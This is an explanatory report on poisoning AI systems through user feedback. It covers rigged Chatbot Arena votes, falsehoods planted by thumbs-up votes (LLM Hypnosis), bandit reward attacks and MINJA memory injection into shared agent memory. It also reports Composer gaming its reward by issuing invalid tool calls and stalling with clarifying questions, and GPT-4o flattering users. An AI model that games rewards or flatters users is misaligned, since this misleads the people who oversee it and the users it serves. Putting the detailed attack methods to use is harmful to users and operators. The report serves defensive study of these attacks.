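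Most of the attack's effect comes from pairing the target with a popular product. In a dataset of industrial products, Zhang and colleagues made 1% of the training histories fake. When these histories consisted of random products followed by the target, the target's chance of appearing in the top ten recommendations rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Placing the popular product just before the target increased the gain to 43 points. With a better choice of products before the pair, fake histories making up 0.5% of the data produced a gain of 37 points. In one example, a metal hose clamp rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a customer whose latest item was a digital caliper.

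Zhang and colleagues then tried an older detector that suspects accounts connected to known fakes through the network of users and items. When set to flag 1% of honest users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as random flagging would have. A second method, which measured how unusual each history looked inside the recommender, distinguished bandwagon histories more easily than the new ones. Recommendations for customers who hadn't just chosen one of the popular products stayed about as accurate as before, so an operator who watched only overall quality would probably miss the attack. The sudden appearance of the same unlikely pair in many histories might reveal it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a detector that looks for this.

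Language models can also help defenders. *SemanticShield* (2025) trains a small one to audit users using information about what the items are, which most earlier detectors ignored. A profile that jumps between unrelated products might look strange as a shopping history even if its numbers look normal. This approach should work better against fake profiles filled with random items than against the personas of Gu and colleagues, which choose items that belong together.

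Attacks that were rarely detected in these experiments might still fail on a large shopping site. *IndirectAD* (2025), which describes another attack that needs few fake accounts, cautions that results on public benchmarks don't show how well the attack would work against a live platform's fraud and bot detection. A shop can check how an account was created, which devices it uses and whether it has ever paid for anything, but the public rating datasets in these studies don't include those records.

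## Thumbs-up votes that change what a language model says

Someone using a chatbot's thumbs-up button can only rate what the chatbot has written, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues showed that such a user can still plant a false statement. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. If the operator trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question. The attack worked well when the retrained model had to pick between two written answers, and much less well when it answered in its own words. The study first appeared in July 2025, with an expanded version at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

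Researchers already knew that bad preference data could damage a model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how easily such data can plant content in a model's responses or make them worse. But researchers studying these attacks typically assumed that the attacker could write both the prompt and the response.

### Getting the model to write the false answer

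Hillel and colleagues invented an animal called a wag, which supposedly lives in the jungles of Africa. A model asked about wags might normally say that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker's prompt contains both statements and tells the model to toss a coin and reply with one of them.

Hillel and colleagues report that, given this instruction, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The last two are small open models with about seven billion parameters. The GPT-5 result shows that a much more capable model will also produce the text an attacker wants to reward. Only the small models went through the training, so the result doesn't show that the votes would change GPT-5.

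A stronger version of the attack ends the prompt with the plain question "What is a wag?" Training then links the false answer to words that other people are likely to use.

### How KTO learns from a single vote

Most of the experiments used KTO, the method that trains on single votes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it partly because companies can collect such votes more cheaply than comparisons between two responses. For each response, KTO calculates

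r = log(probability under the new weights / probability under the reference copy).

If r is positive, training has made the response more likely. KTO compares r with a baseline, z₀, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference copy on average. With equal weight on both kinds of vote, the quantities that training tries to reduce are

loss after a thumbs-up = 1 − σ(β(r − z₀))

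loss after a thumbs-down = 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)).

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how quickly the loss levels off. KTO makes liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely, relative to the model's overall drift.

Suppose training raises the probability of an upvoted answer from 5% to 50%, so r is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value Hillel and colleagues used, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.44 if the baseline stays at 0. If the baseline also rises to 2.3, the loss returns to 0.50. Training therefore favors learning what was distinctive about the liked response, which in this attack is the false claim, over crude changes that affect everything the model writes.

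KTO has some built-in protection against bad votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a response has almost no influence on training once its r is extremely far above or below the baseline. This can help when an upvoted response has an r far below the baseline, because the vote may be wrong. But training usually starts with the new model identical to the reference copy, which makes r zero for every response, so at that point KTO treats planted and honest votes the same way.

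### Why an even split teaches the most

A simplified model shows why the coin toss helps. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers, and gives the false one with probability p. A single adjustable number, θ, sets its preference, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The user gives the false answer a reward of +1 and the true answer −1. The average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and it rises with θ at a rate of 2p(1 − p). This is the expected push that each conversation gives to the model's preference. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01 the push is only about 0.02, so each conversation teaches the model about 25 times less.

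An upvote for a false answer with a probability of 1% changes θ more than an upvote for one with a probability of 50%. But the user would see the 1% answer only once in a hundred conversations. In the other 99, the user would downvote the true answer, and each downvote would have very little effect because the probability of that answer is already close to 100%. At the other extreme, a model that always gives the false answer when told to has nothing more to learn from the votes in that setting.

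This is a simplification of KTO. KTO's average push has the same shape at the first training step, apart from a constant factor, but after that the baseline moves and each response's influence changes with r. A real language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from a coin toss may not carry over to the plain question. The experiments fixed the share of planted examples in advance, so they don't directly test whether an even split is best. The formula does suggest that the split need not be exactly even, since GPT-5's 43% gives a push of 0.49 and Zephyr's 68% gives 0.44.

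### What the votes changed

In the main test, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 200 planted examples and 1,800 examples from a public set of ordinary feedback. They asked the model multiple-choice questions with one false answer and one ordinary answer. Before training, it chose the false answer about 5% of the time. This rose to 51% after training with the coin-toss prompt alone, and to 65% when the prompt also included the plain question.

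Random guessing would score 50% on this test, so the simpler attack took Zephyr from rejecting the invented fact to having no clear preference, and the stronger one made it lean towards the invented fact. For comparison, the researchers also put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to the plain question, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false answer 97% of the time.

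The difference was much larger when the model had to answer in its own words. When the attacker had direct access to the training data, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its answers. With the coin-toss method, the 2026 version reports only 16%, even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them planted. A poster at the same workshop gives lower figures for large training sets, 11% for the invented facts and 8% for fake financial news. The model probably learned mostly which answer to pick when offered a choice, so the free-answer results are the better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

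The fake news consisted of four headlines, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in US interest rates. The researchers used between zero and 1,000 planted examples, alongside up to 10,000 ordinary ones. According to the poster, the stronger attack succeeded 86.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues report that success depended on the number of planted examples, and that adding ordinary feedback didn't remove the effect.

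Ordinary feedback would probably help more if it covered the same subject. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two responses to the same prompt, a KTO update favours the majority's choice if likes and dislikes have equal weight. Feedback about recipes or essays does nothing to correct a claim about wags, so an attacker would do best with a subject that few other people ask about. The dilution result also comes from small datasets. A thousand planted examples make up 9% of the total when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, but would make up 0.1% when mixed with a million.

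The third target was insecure code. The researchers rewarded responses that turned off a program's check on the identity of the website it connects to. In the 2025 version, with 40% of the training data planted, the model produced the insecure pattern in 53% of tests. The 2026 version reports 60%. The experiment covered only one weakness in one kind of request, so it's unclear how easily votes could teach other unsafe habits.

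The model's general ability hardly changed. In the experiment with direct access to the data, the score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. An operator who checked a new model only on such benchmarks would see no sign of the false facts.

The later version also tested DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the effect persists, but the rates were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. If the model started near the 5% seen in the main test, the votes raised its multiple-choice rate by only about six percentage points. DPO may be vulnerable too, but the evidence is much weaker than for KTO.

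The evidence comes mainly from one small model, with some checks on Qwen, and covers only a handful of false claims. The votes were simulated, and the experiments included none of the filtering that a commercial provider might apply, which providers rarely disclose. OpenAI's flattery episode in April 2025 confirms that a major company has used votes as a reward, but Meta gave them only a supporting role. The study shows that votes can train a falsehood into a model's weights, but it is unknown how many votes that would take in a large product.

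### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

More evidence about organised voting comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models. A user types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using essentially the same formula as the reward models described earlier. Rigged votes change a model's rank, not its weights, but the site also shares conversation data with companies to help them improve the unreleased models they are testing.

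Two studies from early 2025 simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Both research groups had warned the site the year before, and neither interfered with the live rankings.

The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter first has to recognise the models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that this was easy. Asking "Who are you?" worked more than 90% of the time for the seven models in that test, but the site already discarded votes when a response named its model. The researchers therefore collected 50 responses from each of 22 models to the same prompt, and trained a simple classifier to recognise one target model by its choice of words. With well-chosen prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Maths problems and prompts in languages other than English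 worked especially well. Using response length alone gave an accuracy of between 63% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Once the voter can recognise the target, the simplest attack is to vote for it whenever it appears. Most conversations are wasted, because the site usually picks other models. The table shows Huang and colleagues' estimates for this method. In the second row, the voter pushes the model down the ranking.

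| Model | Change in rank | Votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs roughly 65 conversations for each useful vote, so a limit on daily use could make the attack much harder, even though the number of votes looks small.

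Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use nearly all of those conversations. Their attacker tries to recognise every model and votes in whichever way helps the target, even when the target is absent. Suppose the target has a rating of 1,200 and a rival just above it has 1,202. The rival meets a third model rated 1,100, and the usual formula gives it a

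1 / (1 + 10^((1100 − 1202) / 400)) = 64%

chance of winning. Under a simple system in which one result can change a rating by up to 4 points, a vote against the rival costs it 4 × 0.64, or about 2.6 points. It falls to 1,199.4, and the target moves ahead without having taken part.

The site recalculates every rating from the full set of votes, so one vote has a much smaller effect in practice. But the recalculation also means that a vote between two other models can change the rival's rating, because that rating depends on the strength of the models the rival has beaten.

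When the attacker cast 20,000 rigged votes and identified every model correctly, this method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only for the target. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. The table's figures are higher, at tens of thousands of conversations, because they assume that the attacker skips every contest without the target.

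In another, more realistic test with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes made mistakes, an attacker with the site's past votes gained about five places, and one who knew only the public ratings gained about three. Publishing votes lets outsiders audit the ranking, but it also makes rigging more effective.

### Detecting and discouraging dishonest voters

The most obvious pattern is a voter who favours one model and abstains whenever that model is absent. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice 100 times in a row. The rule removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who voted this way, but an attacker can avoid it by voting at random when the favoured model is absent.

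Random votes differ from honest ones because honest users tend to prefer the stronger models. Both studies tested a check that calculates how probable a user's whole voting record would be if that user voted like everyone else. It flags users whose records are less probable than 99% of simulated honest records. If the simulation is accurate, the check wrongly flags about 1% of honest users.

This check needs a reasonably long record. Suppose honest users choose the lower-rated model in 30% of contests, while a random voter does so half the time. In 20 contests, an honest user has nearly a 5% chance of choosing the lower-rated model at least ten times, so a random voter's typical record isn't unusual enough to flag. In 100 contests, an honest user has less than a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it at least 50 times. The attacker can therefore evade the check by spreading the votes over many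 accounts, so that each record stays short.

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker can also defeat the check by imitating honest voters, following the public ranking whenever the target is absent. In the attack by Min and colleagues, making about 20% of the votes look normal lowered detection to 20% while reducing the gain in rank by less than 15%. A version that relied only on public ratings was hard to detect even without this disguise.

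One response is for the operator to add random noise to the published ratings, which slightly changes the ranking. Anyone who copies the altered order then votes differently from honest users. More noise improved detection in the simulations by Huang and colleagues, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

Min and colleagues tried removing unlikely votes instead of suspicious users. Their filter drops a vote for the weaker model if the stronger model's chance of winning, based on past results, is above a cut-off. Even with a strict cut-off of 70%, the attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards every honest vote for the weaker model in those contests, which would make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

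Since detection is unreliable, Huang and colleagues concentrated on cost. Without defences, they put the price of an attack at about $440, almost all of it for building the classifier. Accounts and conversations add to this:

total cost = accounts × price per account + conversations × price per conversation + cost of the classifier.

If the site allowed 100 conversations per account, the 45,000 conversations needed to move Gemini from second to first would require 450 accounts. Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors) raises the cost of each action.

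The site could also ignore prompts that someone had used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 on a new prompt and classifier for each conversation, or $99,000 for 45,000 conversations. That estimate is probably too high, because an attacker may not need a new classifier for every prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen in training, and the rigging still worked with such prompts.

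When the studies came out, the site already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attack that imitates honest voters might leave few signs to detect.

The ranking has since changed in ways that could affect rigging. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Under the policy, the site may also show new models more often than others. A few hundred rigged votes could be a large share of a new model's total, and an attacker would need fewer conversations to cast them if the model were shown more often. The policy describes no specific checks for rigged votes, although a site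 has good reason to keep such checks private.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the site has also counted votes from contests that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. This brings in many more votes, which should dilute rigged ones. Arena corrects these votes for two biases: users favour the response on the left, and models do better when the earlier replies in the chat came from the same company's models. Such corrections work because the biases are consistent across many users, whereas a dishonest voter can change tactics.

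In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents that uses more than votes, including whether people download the files an agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. Faking these signals may take more effort than clicking a button, but a determined user could still do it, for example by downloading a file they don't want.

### Protecting votes that go into training

Limiting each user's influence would make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* harder. Under the sliding scale described for spam reports, 200 votes from one account would count as about six single votes. Fake accounts would get round this limit too. The leaderboard studies suggest that logins and limits on use would make fake accounts more expensive to use, but they didn't test how well these measures protect a model in training.

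An operator could also discard votes on answers that the user dictated. In the attack with the invented animal, the model's whole response appears in the prompt, so a program could find it by looking for copied text. Searching for mentions of coins would be less useful, because Hillel and colleagues used several wordings with similar results. A filter for copied text would also discard some honest feedback, for example when someone asks a chatbot to correct one comma in a paragraph. It would probably miss the insecure code, because there the prompt mentions only one setting and the model writes the rest of the program itself.

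Comparing raters is harder for chatbot feedback than for a leaderboard. In the Arena data, each model appears in more than 26,000 contests on average, so the operator can estimate how an honest person would vote. But usually only one person sees a particular chatbot response, so the operator would have to show it to others, as Meta did with paid annotators. They could easily check whether the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day, but many wouldn't notice that a working program had skipped a security check.

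Another possible test is to remove the coin-toss instruction from heavily upvoted prompts and put the remaining question to the model before and after training. A claim that appears only in the later answers would deserve a closer look. One answer may not be enough, because if the retrained model repeats a falsehood 16% of the time, a single try will usually miss it, while ten tries have about an 83% chance of showing it at least once. Someone still has to recognise that the claim is false. Hillel and colleagues' experiments measured the attack and didn't compare defences, so it is still uncertain how well these measures work against planted votes.

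## Rewards taken from live user behaviour: bandit algorithms and Cursor's Composer

Some systems take their rewards from user behaviour, such as finishing an article or keeping a piece of code, instead of explicit ratings, and adjust within hours or even after every click. Researchers have proved that an attacker who can alter the rewards of the simplest such learners can take almost complete control of them with only small changes. Composer, a coding agent, learns from the reactions of people who use the Cursor editor. Its makers have described two failures in its rewards, both caused by the model, and report no attack by users.

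### How a bandit algorithm learns

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and learns only from the reward for the option it chose. A news site might use one to decide which of two articles to feature, with a reward of 1 when a reader finishes the featured article and 0 otherwise. The site doesn't know in advance which article people prefer, so it has to try both while featuring the better one as often as it can.

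One common algorithm, ε-greedy, picks the option with the best average so far, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. Another, called upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest score, where

score = average reward + 3σ√(log t / N).

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option, and σ measures how much rewards vary. The second term favours options with few trials, because their averages are less reliable. Both algorithms rarely try an option with a poor record, so its record has few chances to improve.

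### Why controlling the rewards is cheap

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sits between the users and the algorithm. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose one inferior option, the target, almost every time. The paper measures the size of the attack by the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

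The cheap method is to leave the target alone and lower its rivals' rewards. Suppose article A earns 0.6 on average and article B earns 0.5, and the attacker wants the site to feature B. Cutting 0.2 from each of A's rewards makes A look worse than B. The algorithm then normally features B, and the attacker pays only when a random trial lands on A. If the chance of a random trial in round t is 1/t, the expected number of random trials in T rounds is

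1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T.

This comes to about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds and 14.4 for a million, and half of these trials land on A.

| Rounds | Expected trials of A | Cost of lowering A by 0.2 | Cost of raising B by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.0 | about 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | about 200,000 |

The effort needed to lower A's rewards grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds increases it by less than half. Raising B's rewards takes far more effort because the attacker has to intervene every time the algorithm picks B, which is nearly every round if the attack works.

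This example ignores random variation and assumes that the attacker knows the gap between the articles. Jun and colleagues proved that the attacker doesn't need to know it. Each time the algorithm tries another article, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that article's average a safety margin below the target's. The margin shrinks as the algorithm chooses the target more often, and the total reduction in rewards still grows only with the logarithm of time. In one simulation with a gap of 0.1, an ε-greedy algorithm chose the inferior option 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with six times without the attack. A UCB algorithm chose it in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 times without the attack.

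*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) further reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, to an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. It also proved the first lower limit on that total, which shows that little further reduction is possible for this kind of attack.

### From altered rewards to fake accounts

An ordinary user can't see every reward or rewrite other people's. That would take access to the operator's data systems, which an employee or intruder might have. Jun and colleagues' attacker could also change rewards by any amount, while real systems accept only certain values. For example, if a finished article scores 1, a reward of 0.8 would look wrong. Unlike this attacker, however, a user can often rate things that the algorithm hasn't chosen.

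Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, studied a more realistic attacker, who adds valid ratings from fake accounts but can't touch anyone else's. The attacker waits until the system has some experience of a rival, then adds enough bad ratings to pull its average below a cautious estimate of the target's. Bringing an average m, based on N honest ratings, down to a level L takes

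N × (m − L) / (L − v)

fake ratings with an average value of v. Suppose a restaurant has 100 honest ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and the attacker wants to bring it down to 3. That takes 75 one-star ratings. A mixture averaging two stars would look more natural but would take 150. If the restaurant had only ten honest ratings, eight one-star ratings would be enough.

The damage lasts because an app that stops recommending the restaurant also stops sending it customers whose honest ratings could correct its average. Zeng and colleagues prove that the time UCB waits before trying an option again can grow exponentially with the number of ratings that option already has.

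They tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, trying to promote the least popular one. Over a million rounds, the system chose that film 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake ratings arrived at random times, it chose the film only 0.02% of the time. A version that added at most ten fake ratings per film at a time, with pauses in between, worked equally well, and a detector that checks only for large bursts could miss it.

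The simulated attacker knew how often the system had tried each film and the film's running average, which an outsider might have to guess. The system accepted every rating without checking who sent it and recommended the same films to everyone. As with the recommender experiments on public datasets, the result may not carry over to a platform with fraud checks.

The analysis by Zeng and colleagues also suggests a defence. If honest ratings keep arriving for every option, including those the system rarely recommends, the attacker may have to keep falsifying ratings for as long as the attack lasts. A restaurant app gets some of these honest ratings because people also find restaurants in other ways. A system that receives feedback only on what it shows would have to keep showing options that look poor to get such ratings, which would make it somewhat worse even when nobody is attacking it.

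### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). It renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor has published accounts of live training for two products, an autocomplete feature called Tab and the agent Composer.

Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

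0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore earns more by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training nudges the model's weights according to

change in weights ∝ R × ∇log π(a | s),

where R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

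The formula strictly holds only for data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version and collect new reactions before the next step. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The simplified reward gives a rough idea of how many false signals an attacker would need. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If fake accounts that always accept it supplied a little over 6% of the responses, the acceptance rate would pass 25% and the model would learn to show it. If honest users accepted it only 5% of the time, the fake accounts would have to supply about 21%. These shares would be very hard to reach for a common kind of edit, but easier for edits involving a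 programming library that few people use. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Composer does larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Composer's training cycle, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), meaning training by reward.

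1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant losses in quality.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built mostly from its own private code. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says the company keeps that code out of training. He says Cursor also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and written comments to find weaknesses to fix in later versions.

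Jackson and colleagues report gains for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first two results are encouraging but modest. They are also based on much the same user reactions that supply the reward, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

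### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose a success earned +1 and a failure −1, and the model had a 30% chance of succeeding. A real attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

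In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never pushed it back towards editing, and without a fix the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate of editing.

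In both cases the model gamed the reward. The users were trying to get their work done, and Jackson and colleagues report no attack by any of them. Cursor found more reward gaming while training Composer 2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), but it occurred on artificial coding tasks and didn't depend on user feedback.

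Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with when the users are real, because a model that cheats on an artificial test gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code are less forgiving. This is a good argument when users are honest and can see the fault, as they could with a broken tool call. It doesn't cover users who want Composer to learn a bad habit, or faults that users don't notice, such as a missing security check.

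### What the failures suggest about hostile users

Composer's failures show that rewards based on user behaviour can have gaps, and that training can expose those gaps even when nobody is looking for them. The failures suggest, but don't show, that hostile users could find such gaps too. For example, someone could let Composer write insecure code in a throwaway project and keep all of it, which the system might count as a success. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss how Cursor would treat such an account.

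A hostile user would find it harder to exploit the rewards than Composer did. Composer's bad habits raised its rewards across all of Cursor's traffic, while an attacker controls only some accounts and can reward only what the model writes for those accounts. Jackson and colleagues also describe the reward as so noisy that training needs large batches of data to make progress, and batches that large would dilute a few false signals.

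Because the cycle is short, an attacker might see within a day whether a trick had worked, and Cursor could release a correction just as quickly if it noticed the problem.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would give each user more influence. Ten dishonest users make up 5% of a group of 200 but only 0.001% of a million. But the harm would be confined to that organisation, and an employer can identify its own staff more easily than a public service can identify strangers. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours between user messages. It would then get fewer user judgements, each on a complete piece of work, so a false one might have more effect on training.

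Other developers also train on live use. Cognition, another coding company, says feedback from real users directly drives its training runs. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) introduces a framework for training a personal agent on its owner's replies, corrections and repeated questions while the owner uses it. If the agent serves only one person, false feedback from that person mostly harms them. But the framework can also learn from what an agent's tools return, which may include text written by strangers.

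### The flattering update that passed OpenAI's tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is better evidence that ratings can shift a deployed model when nobody means any harm. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Ordinary users probably pushed the model in the same direction by preferring agreeable answers, so the episode is little help in judging whether a small hostile group could have done it. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* describes the reverse problem, in which models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate vulnerable users for good ratings.

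OpenAI reports that the update generally did well on its standard tests before release, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

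The A/B test had an important weakness because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs votes, among other things, and this update had added those votes to the reward. A model that has learned to win votes by flattering people will tend to look better in a test that counts votes. Cursor runs a similar risk when it judges Composer by how many edits users keep.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future launches, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. These changes make sense for a model that is updated infrequently. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, whereas a five-hour cycle allows nearly five new versions of Composer a day, too many for experts to spend significant time with each.

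### Testing a model that changes every few hours

Automated tests can stop a model version that has become clearly worse at its job. They are less likely to catch a narrow attack, since planted falsehoods can leave general benchmark scores almost unchanged. If an unwanted behaviour appears in one request out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. Operators can write extra tests for sensitive subjects, but only for problems they have thought of.

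Frequent updates can also hide a slow decline. Suppose each new version scores 0.1 percentage points lower than the last on some test, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. With a new version every five hours, the model would lose 14.4 points in 30 days, even though each version had passed a comparison with the one before it. An operator can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as the previous one, and by tracking rates over weeks, such as how often the model makes an edit.

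## Shared agent memory: one user's queries and another user's answers

When an agent keeps one memory for all its users, a false record can change the next person's answer without the model being retrained. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant such records just by asking questions. The attack, called MINJA, worked about three-quarters of the time in tests where the honest questions never mentioned the patient or product under attack. A smaller study from January 2026 found that a few correct records about the same patient stopped most attempts. Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user's false records from directly affecting another's answers, and the available tests suggest that it lowers performance by at most a few percentage points.

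### How a question becomes a false record

The agents in these studies learn from worked examples. After each task, the agent saves the user's question and the steps it took to answer. When a new question arrives, the system finds the records with the most similar questions and gives them to the model as examples. All users' records go into the same store.

Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to search its patient database. An attacker with an ordinary login wants anyone who asks about patient A to get patient B's data, so that a doctor might read the wrong prescription. The attacker can't edit the memory or the doctor's question, and an agent asked a normal question about patient A has no reason to look up patient B.

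MINJA uses what Dong and colleagues call bridging steps to give the model a reason to search for patient B when asked about patient A. In this case, the steps amount to a claim that the hospital now keeps patient A's data under patient B. The false record starts with that claim and continues with a normal search for patient B. A model that uses the record as an example tends to repeat the claim and then the search.

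The attacker has to get the agent to write all this itself, so they ask a genuine question about patient A and add an indication prompt, which presents the false claim as background information about the database. The agent accepts the claim, searches for patient B and saves the exchange.

The question in that first record is long and odd, so it may not closely resemble anything a doctor would ask. The attacker therefore repeats the question with a little less added text each time, which Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. The agent now has the earlier false records to follow, so it keeps switching the patients even as the added text shrinks. After four or five cuts the added text is gone, and the memory contains a plain question about patient A with steps that look up patient B.

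When a doctor asks something similar about patient A, the system is likely to retrieve that record, since similarity doesn't measure truth.

Shortening mattered less than one might expect. In a test on three pairs of medications, leaving out this step lowered injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%. A defence that caught only the final, clean-looking records would therefore probably fail to stop most attacks.

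### Results on three types of agent

Dong and colleagues tested an agent that writes code to search hospital databases (EHRAgent), one that shops on a simulated website (RAP), and one that answers multiple-choice exam questions. They used nine victim-target pairs (the thing under attack and its replacement) for each combination of agent, model and dataset. For each pair, the attacker started with 15 questions, mixed at random with 50 honest ones. For the exam agent, the numbers were 10 and 30.

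| Agent and model | Dataset | What the attacker swaps | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | One medication for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam agent, GPT-4 | MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |
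| Exam agent, GPT-4o | MMLU | The right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |

Dong and colleagues measured injection success as the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the planned false steps, and it averaged 98.2%. They then measured attack success on new questions about the victim. It averaged 76.8% and ranged from 30% to 100% for individual pairs. The attacker writes the questions used for injection but has to guess what other people will ask, which may explain part of the difference between the two rates.

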